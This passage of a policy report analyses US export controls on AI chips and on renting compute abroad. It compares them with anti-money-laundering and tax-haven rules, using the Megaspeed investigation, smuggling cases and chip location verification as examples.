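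7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

President Biden's 2023 AI order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about 43 times the limit. The table compares the limit with that threshold and with the compute used to train three models. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 are calculated from details their developers published, while the figure for Grok 4 is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

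| Training run or limit | Operations | Multiple of what 12 million TPP gives in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 16 |
| Reporting line in the 2023 order | 10²⁶ | 43 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 210 |

Developers have published little about how they trained the leading models of 2026, but those models probably took at least as much compute as Grok 4. A single data centre at the limit is therefore no use for training such a model from scratch.

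A company could still do many other things with 760 chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP. At that rate, 760 chips would take about five months to train it. V3 is now two years old and well behind the frontier, but it was among the best open models when it came out. A company could also use the chips to adapt an existing model, which takes far fewer operations than training a new one, or to run a model for customers.

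#### A 2026 chip

Nvidia's Rubin, its new data centre chip for 2026, does about 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second in training by the company's published figures. That gives a TPP of 140,000, so the limit allows about 86 of them. (A faster mode for running models could raise the TPP and lower the number further.) With the same 40 percent and 90 days,

86 × 1.75 × 10¹⁶ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations

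This is twice the H100 result because the calculation uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. In 8-bit training, 760 H100s would also reach 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The BIS limit doesn't loosen as chips get faster, but better training methods can still loosen it because they produce a stronger model from the same number of operations.

The newer chips do make the permitted amount harder to notice. The 760 H100s fill about 95 servers, but Nvidia fits 72 Rubins in a single rack, so 86 Rubins take up little more than one rack.

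#### Speed and total use

The limit applies to how much computing power a data centre provides at one time, not to how long a customer may use it. In a year, 760 H100s could do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit training. The cash rule has the same gap, since a customer can deposit exactly $10,000 every day for a year, or $3.65 million in total, without triggering a cash report.

Egan and Heim wanted a threshold based on the total number of operations instead, which would catch a long, slow training run. But the provider doesn't know the total when it signs the contract, whereas it can count the chips on the first day. The choice between the two measures matters little for frontier training, because 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but it matters more for a model like DeepSeek-V3.

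### Use spread across several providers

BIS adds up use across linked data centres, much as the Treasury has since 1987 required banks to add up each day's cash transactions. The chip rule is stricter in one respect, because use counts towards the limit for as long as it continues, whereas a bank's total for cash reports resets every day.

Adding up computing power across sites works best when one company runs them all, since it has every contract and bill. If a group buys the same amount, below the limit, from each of ten unrelated providers, each provider sees only a tenth of the total. Morrison Foerster explain that data centres can count as "linked" through digital connections, so the definition might cover separate companies whose machines work together on one training run. But a provider needs a licence only if it knows the facts that require one, and it may not know about the other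 nine.

Physical limits make it harder to evade a threshold by splitting up chips than by splitting up cash. Three deposits at three banks add up to the same money as one large deposit, but chips in ten cities are less useful for training than the same chips in one building. They have to exchange data constantly, and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a data centre. Researchers have developed training methods that need less of this exchange, so these limits may come to matter less. They already matter little for work that divides easily, such as running a finished model or testing many small ones.

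Export law already forbids acting with intent to evade its rules, which is the nearest equivalent to the structuring offence. But using several providers doesn't prove such intent, since many companies do so in case one fails or because no single provider has enough chips available.

#### Two ways banks share information

Banks have tried two ways to detect laundering that spans several institutions. One is voluntary information sharing, which American law allows between registered institutions that suspect laundering. More than 7,200 have registered, but according to FinCEN, only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing in the 2025 fiscal year, or 1.4 percent of the total.

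The other starts with the government. Investigators give FinCEN the names of suspects, and FinCEN asks banks across the country whether they have accounts or transactions for them. In the same year, it sent 1,065 requests covering 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per name. This suggests that a central request can reveal activity that no single bank could see.

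For compute, BIS could ask every large provider about a named Chinese group in the same way. This would take less work than in banking because there are fewer providers to ask, but it works only if BIS already suspects the group. A lower reporting threshold would help with groups it doesn't suspect. If providers had to report any Chinese group using more than 1.2 million TPP, about 76 H100s, BIS could add up ten rentals that each fell just below the licence limit. To stay below the reporting threshold too, the group would have to split the same total among 100 providers. BIS could total the reports correctly only if every provider had traced its tenant to the same parent company.

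Providers may hesitate to share customer information with each other, because such sharing between competitors can break antitrust law. Egan and Heim therefore asked the US government to publish guidance on what providers may share.

### The Cloud Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, announced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. It would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Privacy law now generally bars providers from giving customers' content or records to the government, so a company that reports a suspicion takes a legal risk, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Gottheimer's office. The bill would add exceptions to that law. It went to the House Judiciary Committee on 30 June, according to the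 official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026).

Moolenaar said the bill "will require" providers to verify their users' identity, but its text only permits them to report. A provider could still comply without asking its customers anything.

A voluntary scheme avoids the worst of the crying-wolf problem because providers don't need to protect themselves against fines. But the same model predicts very little reporting. With no expected fine, any cost is enough to stop a report, and reporting a tenant who pays $12 million a year could be very costly. Some providers would still report out of patriotism, or because a scandal would hurt them more than losing a tenant. The banks' voluntary sharing scheme also suggests low use, though the comparison is loose because those banks share mainly with each other.

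A foreign data centre has more reason to report, since BIS can block its future chips. But the bill changes an American privacy law, which mainly binds American providers. A provider with data centres in the United States, which the November rule leaves out, risks little by not reporting. It may also be unsure what to report, because the rental itself is usually legal. Its reports could then consist largely of customers' nationalities, which would be of little use to the Commerce Department and unfair to the customers.

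In January, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS punish violations. That would give providers a clearer idea of what counts as misuse, as *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. Together, the two bills would be more like the banking system, with a rule that customers can break and a legal way for providers to report violations.

If Congress later made reporting compulsory, the number of reports would probably stay manageable. Suppose 500 providers each reported 20 customers a year. Twenty officials could read all 10,000 reports if each read two every working day. FinCEN receives more than 10,000 reports a day, so a cloud provider could report fairly freely without burying the reports that matter. The penalty for failing to report one customer should still be modest, because a provider that fears a ruinous fine may not only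 report doubtful customers but also drop them.

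## How do chips and computing power reach barred users through third countries?

A customer can stay just below a limit by splitting an order among several providers. It can also avoid the rule by moving to a country the rule doesn't cover, or by having a company from a trusted country buy on its behalf. Economists have measured this kind of avoidance best in tax havens, where they can follow bank deposits from one place to another.

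### Deposits after the 2009 tax haven treaties

In April 2009, G20 leaders threatened sanctions against tax havens that would not share bank information. The OECD published a list of uncooperative havens the same day, and a haven could get off it by signing at least 12 information treaties. Such a treaty let French tax officials ask Jersey for the account details of a dentist in Lyon whom they suspected of hiding money there. Havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. Some reached 12 partly by signing with places such as Greenland and the Faroe Islands, where few of their depositors lived.

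Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman studied the results in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014). They used quarterly Bank for International Settlements figures on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositor's country, from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. This let them compare French deposits in Jersey before and after the treaty with deposits from countries that had no treaty with Jersey.

A treaty between a haven and another country reduced that country's deposits in the haven by about 11 percent. Savers who moved their money mostly kept it abroad, and deposits rose in havens that had no treaty with their country. Havens as a whole held about $2.7 trillion in both 2007 and 2011.

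If French savers had $1 billion in Jersey, an official in Paris who looked only at Jersey would see $110 million leave and might think the treaty was working, even though the total across all havens had barely changed. BIS could make the same mistake with chips if it measures success by how few suspicious shipments still pass through Malaysia.

In July 2005, Swiss banks began to withhold tax on the interest they paid to people living in the EU. Johannesen's *Tax Evasion and Swiss Bank Deposits* (2014) found that EU residents' deposits fell by 30 to 40 percent relative to those of other foreigners around the time the tax began. Part of the fall seems to have come from savers who kept their accounts but put them in the name of an offshore company, which did not have to pay the tax.

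Rules that cover more countries have worked better. In 2017, around 100 countries began to send each other account information automatically rather than on request. The EU Tax Observatory estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two thirds in ten years. But Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) found that some deposits moved to the United States, which had not joined. How much activity a rule pushes elsewhere seems to depend largely on how many attractive places it doesn't cover.

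### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

People with money to hide don't always go to the places with the worst reputations. Between 2007 and 2015, about 10,000 foreign customers moved roughly €200 billion through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. Many were from Russia and other former Soviet countries. The law firm Bruun & Hjejle, which investigated for the bank, had examined about 6,200 customers by September 2018, starting with the riskiest, and found most of them suspicious. Nobody has established how much of the €200 billion was criminal.

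Neither Estonia nor Denmark was on a FATF list, and both were in the EU. A correspondent bank in New York would see a payment from the Estonian branch as coming from a large Danish bank. Howard Wilkinson, a manager at the branch, noticed that one customer, a British partnership called Lantana Trade, had filed false accounts with Britain's company register. He reported his concerns internally in December 2013. Through a British partnership, a Russian owner could appear to the New York bank as a British customer of a Danish bank in Estonia.

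The customers may have chosen the branch for its reputable location or because it asked few questions, and probably for both reasons. Either way, country lists did little to help the American banks, because the weakness was in one branch. Danske had also misled those banks about its controls. In December 2022 it pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

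### Megaspeed

The company in the chip trade's best-known case, Megaspeed, is also based in a reputable jurisdiction, Singapore. ABC News reports that it provides computing power to Chinese companies from Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. That business was lawful in itself until November 2026. Investigators want to know whether some of the chips also went to China.

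#### Ownership and growth

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer and registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). It took its present name in March 2023, when all its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a businesswoman from Hong Kong. By November 2023 she was no longer listed as a director, and an entity owned by James Tan, a Singaporean businessman, held all the shares.

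A supplier who looked up the company in 2024 would therefore have found a Singaporean owner. Yet Singapore's government describes Alice Huang as chief executive, chairperson and one of the key controllers at the time of its 2025 investigation. Culper Research, a short seller, quoted an employee who called her "actually still our boss". That quotation would be weak evidence without the government's description, because short sellers profit when share prices fall.

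Megaspeed's total assets grew about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion. In an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, Republican Senator Tom Cotton put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data centre sales the year before (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025). Nvidia's data centre revenue was about $115 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so 2 percent would be $2.3 billion, enough to buy about 58,000 chips at $40,000 each.

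A headline displayed with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* gives a larger figure of more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. The headline doesn't show how much of this went through Megaspeed, or whether "sales to China" includes chips that stayed in Malaysia and served Chinese tenants.

#### The investigations

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to an official statement reported in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month.

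Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025. The country's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang*, reports that companies under investigation had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations.

On 24 June 2025 BIS visited Megaspeed for a post-shipment verification, which checks that exported goods are where they should be. Singapore first learned of the American interest in the company through this visit, although both countries had been investigating it for months. Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang and took her passport the same day. The US Justice Department later took the lead in the American criminal investigation.

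Singapore needed records from abroad to find out where the servers had gone. It asked the US authorities several times to help it get cooperation from Supermicro, an American server supplier, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes the help as limited. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations. They judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, issued a stern warning and barred her from returning. The investigation into Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

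#### The dispute in November 2026

Barred users can obtain computing power through third countries in two main ways. An intermediary can buy chips and re-export them illegally, or keep them in a data centre abroad and rent out remote access, which export controls on the chips themselves may not cover. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, was helping Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

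The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had for months wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. The Commerce Department had not acted. Commerce "has the pen", he said in the interview, which *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) also reports. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides.

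A second dispute is over whether Nvidia slowed the investigation. In *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, 吳 (2026) recounts American newspaper reports that the Commerce Department's work stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025. In a joint statement meant to correct what they called inaccurate information, the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) said that the Justice Department took over after the site visit and the investigation did not stop. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused its own work because the Justice Department asked for the case. The last two accounts are compatible, since Commerce could have paused its work while the Justice Department continued.

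Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. In November 2026 it said that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate. By 11 November nobody had reported any charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia. Cotton's letter, which draws on an investigation by *The New York Times*, describes near-empty offices and a Malaysian data centre where US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. These chips had not gone to China when officials found them, but they were not serving tenants in Malaysia either.

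The public record shows that Megaspeed grew very quickly, that its registered ownership didn't match who controlled it, and that two governments had reason to investigate. It does not yet show that Megaspeed shipped a restricted chip to China.

### Smuggling, false declarations and rental

Reports about China's access to American chips often combine three activities that differ in law and in what an inspector would find.

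| Route | Where the chips end up | Legal position | Indication of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling of hardware | In China | Illegal without a licence | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024 |
| False declaration about the end user | With someone the seller didn't approve, in China or elsewhere | Fraud against the seller, and often an export offence | $390 million of servers in one Singapore case |
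| Rental abroad | In the foreign data centre | Generally lawful until November 2026 | About 13,000 H100s' worth of electricity for one tenant |

The first two routes overlap, because a smuggler who buys from an authorised dealer usually has to lie about the customer. The figures in the table therefore can't be added together.

#### Hardware

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the total from press reports, online offers and traders' claims. Megaspeed's 58,000 chips would be about 40 percent of the median, so an error about one company can substantially change the estimated total.

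Cotton's letter cites a *Financial Times* estimate that China bought $1 billion of controlled chips in three months of 2025. The newspaper found servers with eight B200s selling there for about $490,000, or roughly $61,000 per chip. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips. Buying at that rate for a year would total about 65,000 chips, within the range Grunewald and Fist gave for 2024.

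Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, and the authorities seized $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). The smuggled chips included Nvidia H200s. The US announced the pleas on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers.

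In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison for each export violation, according to the Department of Justice. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people in a much larger case with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Department of Justice reports the FBI's allegation that they conspired to sell servers worth billions of dollars, which is more than any defendant has admitted to so far. Police arrested two of the three, and the third is a fugitive (MLex, 2026).

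#### False declarations

Singapore's main prosecution concerns what buyers told their suppliers. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), three key officers of the Aperia group told Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that one of the group's companies would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Prosecutors say this was false. They have also charged the controller of a fourth company, who allegedly told Supermicro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out.

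Reuters put the value of the alleged fraud at $390 million in 2025. The police have blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, which they say one defendant bought partly with S$38 million in criminal proceeds. The fraud charges carry up to 20 years in prison. The courts have not yet reached a verdict.

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors need a lie told in Singapore to bring a case. If Aperia had told Dell that the servers were for Shanghai, Dell would presumably have refused to sell, and Singapore would have had no fraud to prosecute. The approach works well against a dishonest buyer but does nothing about a seller who knows the real customer and ships anyway. It also depends on evidence from places Singapore's police cannot search. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, told reporters in March 2025 that "we have no visibility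 beyond our borders", according to a transcript from his ministry.

#### Rental

There is no reliable total for this route because nobody had to report lawful rental contracts, but individual contracts show that it was large. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips, in 32 racks, for a data centre whose customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. At the B200's score of 36,000 TPP each, the chips total about 83 million TPP, or seven times what a data centre may now provide to Chinese groups without a licence.

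A Megaspeed unit rented 18 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, which gives a similar indication. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, that could run about 13,000 of them, or 17 times the new limit. But a lease for electricity doesn't prove that the unit installed that many chips.

The INF Tech contract required no smuggling or false papers. A Chinese company that could legally rent thousands of the newest chips had little reason to pay a smuggler 50% more for the same hardware, unless it needed secrecy or feared that Washington would close the route. Now that the US has restricted rental, some of that demand may move to illegal routes, and some will presumably go to Chinese chips or the H200s that Washington has approved for sale.

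### Does the list only follow the last route?

Of the five countries that BIS named in November, all but Brazil had already appeared in a public case. Megaspeed and the Aperia prosecution involved Singapore, and both Megaspeed and the Florida defendants allegedly sent goods through Malaysia. Thailand also appeared in the Florida charges, and the INF Tech contract was in Indonesia.

The timing also suggests that the rule was a reaction to the scandal, though the scandal probably determined when the rule came out more than whether there would be one. BIS released it four days after Jensen Huang resigned, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. But The Information described a remote-access rule as "long-awaited" while the Commerce Department was still finishing it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee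 on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes "for years".

Smugglers can see from a list based on past cases where officials are already looking. A front company that used to order through Johor can set up in the Philippines or Mexico, where the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement. It could also use the United States, as Hao Global did. A front company with American owners on paper avoids the five-country licence and gets some of the benefit that Danske's customers got from a European bank.

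BIS has also been relaxing the rules for one transit hub, the United Arab Emirates. In July 2026 it announced that it would remove the country from Country Group D:4, whose members need a licence for advanced chips, and let the government and certain companies there receive AI chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) cites the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion. Even if that commitment is sincere and effective, smugglers will consider Dubai if they are looking for a well-connected place where controls have just been relaxed.

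The rental limit covers data centres in every foreign country, so it is much harder than the five-country licence to avoid by moving elsewhere. A Chinese tenant who leaves Johor for Manila faces the same limit of 12 million TPP. In this way the rental limit resembles automatic exchange among 100 tax authorities, while the five-country licence is closer to the 2009 treaties. Automatic exchange left out the United States, and so does the rental limit, although for a different reason.

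### What moving costs an evader

The reply is that a list can work even if evaders find another route, because switching routes is expensive. Suppose a front company forwards 1,000 chips a year to China through Malaysia, at $40,000 each. After the new rule, it spends $2 million on an office, a warehouse and new contacts in the Philippines, and its customers wait six months for their chips. If each chip does work worth $2 an hour, the wait costs them $8.8 million. Together, the move and the delay add about $10,800 per chip, or 27 percent of the price.

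A smaller smuggler with 50 chips would spend the same $2 million setting up, or $40,000 per chip before any delay costs, and would probably give up. A country list is therefore likely to drive out small smugglers first and leave more of the trade to large, well-financed ones, who are also harder to catch.

Prices in the *Financial Times* suggest that evasion was already expensive in 2025. Chinese buyers paid about 50 percent more for smuggled B200 servers than American customers did, so a fixed budget bought them a third less computing power. That is a real handicap in frontier training, which requires tens of thousands of chips at once. But those buyers accepted the extra cost, and a further 27 percent would not stop all of them. Smuggled chips also come without official support, although Cotton's letter describes repairing them as a cottage industry in China.

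The delay in switching routes matters most, and it shrinks if the evader prepares the next route in advance. If BIS takes two years to recognise and list a new route, and the evader takes six months to move to another, an unprepared evader loses six months in every thirty. An evader that keeps a second company ready in another country might lose only a few weeks. BIS could make evasion harder by listing countries sooner or checking more places before a scandal, but each new country listed would subject many more lawful buyers to the rules.

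The reply therefore holds insofar as a country list makes evasion more expensive, but such lists have not worked well as barriers in either field. The 2009 treaties did little to reduce offshore deposits overall, and earlier chip controls left a market that a *Financial Times* investigation put at $1 billion in one quarter.

### Listing companies instead of countries

A government can also name the intermediary. In finance, for example, FinCEN proposed on 13 February 2018 to bar ABLV, a large Latvian bank with many foreign customers, from holding correspondent accounts in the United States. Depositors withdrew about €600 million within days, and later that month the European Central Bank declared the bank failing or likely to fail. Country listings, by comparison, reduce inflows by a few percent of quarterly GDP.

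ABLV was vulnerable because it had a licence, a balance sheet and depositors who would react to bad news, so it could not quickly become a different bank. A company with an 18-megawatt data centre is in a similar position, and after Megaspeed went on the Entity List, its landlord began to end contracts. A reseller with a rented office, however, can register a new company within days and start ordering again. Listing names is therefore likely to work better against renting out computing power than against chip smuggling.

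A rule tied to a named customer applies whatever route the goods take. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, sent machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese customer on the Entity List, without a licence. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the machines and the most the law allows, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The licence requirement still applied despite the stop in Korea, and BIS did not have to put Korea on a list.

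Even that penalty deters only if detection is fairly likely. If the machines earned a gross profit of 47 percent, or $59 million, a company that cared only about money would break the rule whenever it thought its chance of paying the penalty was below 23 percent ($59 million ÷ $252 million). Prison sentences and the loss of export rights make breaking the rule less attractive. In the Applied Materials case, the employees and executives responsible also lost their jobs.

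A list of names works only if officials first discover the right name. Cotton's letter describes chips reaching Megaspeed through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company already under US sanctions. BIS extended the Entity List to listed companies' affiliates only in September 2025, and then suspended that change. In this case, a proper ownership check could achieve more than another entry on the list.

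Listing companies by name is also slow when officials disagree. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) found that the company was still not on the Entity List on 10 November 2026, about 17 months later. Nvidia's decision covered only its own dealings, while a listing would have alerted every supplier of American chips. Under a country licence, officials see each application before the chips leave, so they don't have to identify a suspect company first. But this also makes every honest buyer in Malaysia wait because the US has been slow to list one company.

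## Where does the comparison between money and compute fail?

A FATF listing and an American chip licence both burden honest buyers, but governments use them for different ends. FATF lists a country to make it reform, and expects it to leave the list. The United States restricts chips mainly so that China has less computing power, and it gives China no action plan to complete. Chips also differ from money in who makes them, how easily officials can find them and how fast they go out of date, and several of these differences favour the chip rules.

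### Denial and reform

Denying access to chips can work without the target's cooperation. A FATF listing achieves no reform in a country whose government ignores it, but a Chinese company that can't get 10,000 chips is worse off whatever its government thinks. The aim of the chip rules against China is therefore easier to achieve. Their weakness is that China's best response is to build its own chips, which would eventually make the restrictions useless, whereas a grey-listed country's simplest way out is to improve its controls.

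The five countries that now need licences are more like the countries FATF lists, because the United States wants help from their police and customs officers. The chip rule will probably be less effective than a grey listing at getting that help, because Malaysia doesn't know what it would receive in return.

Washington's policy towards China also stops short of full denial. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS considers licences for H200-class chips only if total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of what customers in the United States have received. This ration is meant to keep the United States ahead, and it could do so even if Chinese companies trained excellent models. Anyone who fears a particular level of Chinese capability would call that outcome a failure.

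### One government's control of supply

The chip tiers are quick to introduce because they depend on one government's control over supply, whereas FATF's standards depend on the agreement of more than 200 countries and territories. BIS put the November rule into effect without waiting for public comments, while FATF added Bulgaria to its grey list 17 months after the country's evaluation.

One government can also undo compute rules quickly. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule four months after the Biden administration issued it. In November 2025, BIS suspended its rule on blacklisted companies' affiliates for a year, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) reports that BIS issued the remote-access rule on the day President Trump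 left for Asia, where he expected his third meeting of the year with Xi Jinping. A data centre operator that spends money on compliance has to guess whether the rule will still apply after the next summit. By contrast, no single finance minister could offer to take Iran off the FATF black list in exchange for a trade deal, because the other members would have to agree.

Congress could make the chip rules harder to bargain away. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects it to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The act would write into law, for at least 18 months, the restrictions on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. That is still short compared with the 25 years FATF has been listing countries. American control of supply also depends on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies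 make much of the equipment in chip factories, and some senators want to compel both countries to match US restrictions.

Control by one government therefore helps the chip rules in their first year or two but will probably hurt them over a decade. FATF's procedure is slower, but it has outlasted many changes of government, partly because FATF members helped write the standards they apply to each other.

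### Fewer suppliers, fewer customers

More than 11,000 institutions use SWIFT, and the world's banks hold billions of accounts. The market for AI chips is much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's designs making up much of the rest. TSMC makes most of these chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory the chips need. According to Synergy Research Group, Amazon, Microsoft and Google received more than 60 percent of cloud infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2025. Probably no more than a few dozen organisations could pay for a frontier training run.

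There are so few cloud companies that they could run checks banks could hardly attempt. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) proposes private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they share without showing each other the rest of their lists. A provider could then learn that a customer just under a limit was also renting heavily elsewhere. Checking every pair of companies would take 190 comparisons for twenty providers and about 60 million for 11,000 banks. Heim and Egan also suggest that cloud companies report every six months how much computing power they have contracted to each region, which would show a sudden rise in small rentals to China.

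The chip market is concentrated only at the top, though. Nvidia sells to server makers, who sell to resellers, who sell to companies that may be only a month old. McGuire reports that Jensen Huang argued to senators that he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold chips to. Concentration also lets one company's mistakes do more damage. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, when Megaspeed had no customers, and Megaspeed went on to buy billions of dollars of chips. McGuire takes the hearings as a warning about leaving enforcement to private companies.

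Of all the differences, this one still favours the chip rules most, at least for renting and very large purchases. BIS could plausibly know every provider able to rent out 10,000 advanced chips. Its position is closer to a bank supervisor's when it comes to eight-chip servers in a reseller's warehouse.

### Finding a chip by its reply time

Unlike a dollar's location, a chip's location can be checked remotely. Recent Nvidia chips can prove their identity cryptographically, and the time a chip takes to respond limits how far away it can be. This could help check an exporter's declaration that a chip is in Johor, for example.

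1. A "landmark" server in Singapore, whose location officials know, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. Only a device with that key could produce the signature.
3. The server measures the time from question to answer. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond that passed.

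The true distance is usually much shorter than this maximum. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two thirds the speed of light, cables take detours, and the chip takes time to sign. A chip 30 km away could in theory answer in 0.3 milliseconds but might take 2.

| Time until the answer reaches Singapore | Greatest possible distance | Could the chip be in China? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | No |
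| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | No, since even Hainan, in the far south, is nearly 2,000 km away |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Yes, Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, but so could a chip in Johor on a slow network |

A smuggler can delay an answer but can't make it arrive faster than light, so a fast answer is strong evidence of where the chip is, while a slow one is only a reason to look further. To fake a fast answer from Shenzhen, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a computer near Singapore. That would be difficult, and the smuggler would have to do it for every chip.

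TechSpot cites Tim Fist's view that the method would locate chips only to the level of a country, and even that is hard near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a chip would have to answer a landmark there within about 0.9 milliseconds to show that it is not in China, which leaves little time to sign the answer. Officials would have to put the landmark closer to the chip or combine several landmarks.

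If somebody smuggles a chip into China and never connects it to the internet, it won't respond to location checks. Inspectors can still learn from the missing responses. If 200 of a Malaysian operator's 2,000 chips stop responding, inspectors know which building to visit and which serial numbers to ask for. But location checks, like chip counts, do nothing about remote use.

Price isn't a serious obstacle to verifying where chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, which estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. IAPS thinks the system might also need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure equals the price of about 310 chips at $40,000 each. Engineers have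 already demonstrated the method on H100s, using servers that Google rents out.

The stronger objection is that foreign buyers may not trust a chip that reports to an American server. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has denied that they contain kill switches or back doors. Delay-based checks need neither, and they don't reveal the data on the chip or the chip's exact location. But a Brazilian ministry can't easily confirm that a firmware update does only what Nvidia claims, and some governments may prefer a worse chip from Huawei. Publishing the code for outside experts to inspect would partly address this worry.

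#### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March, and in November Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

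The act wouldn't necessarily require location checks based on reply time, because the March text would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman points out that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so operators might have time to prepare. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. The bill would also let it accept companies' own statements about where their chips are, which would invite the same paper compliance that FATF has struggled with.

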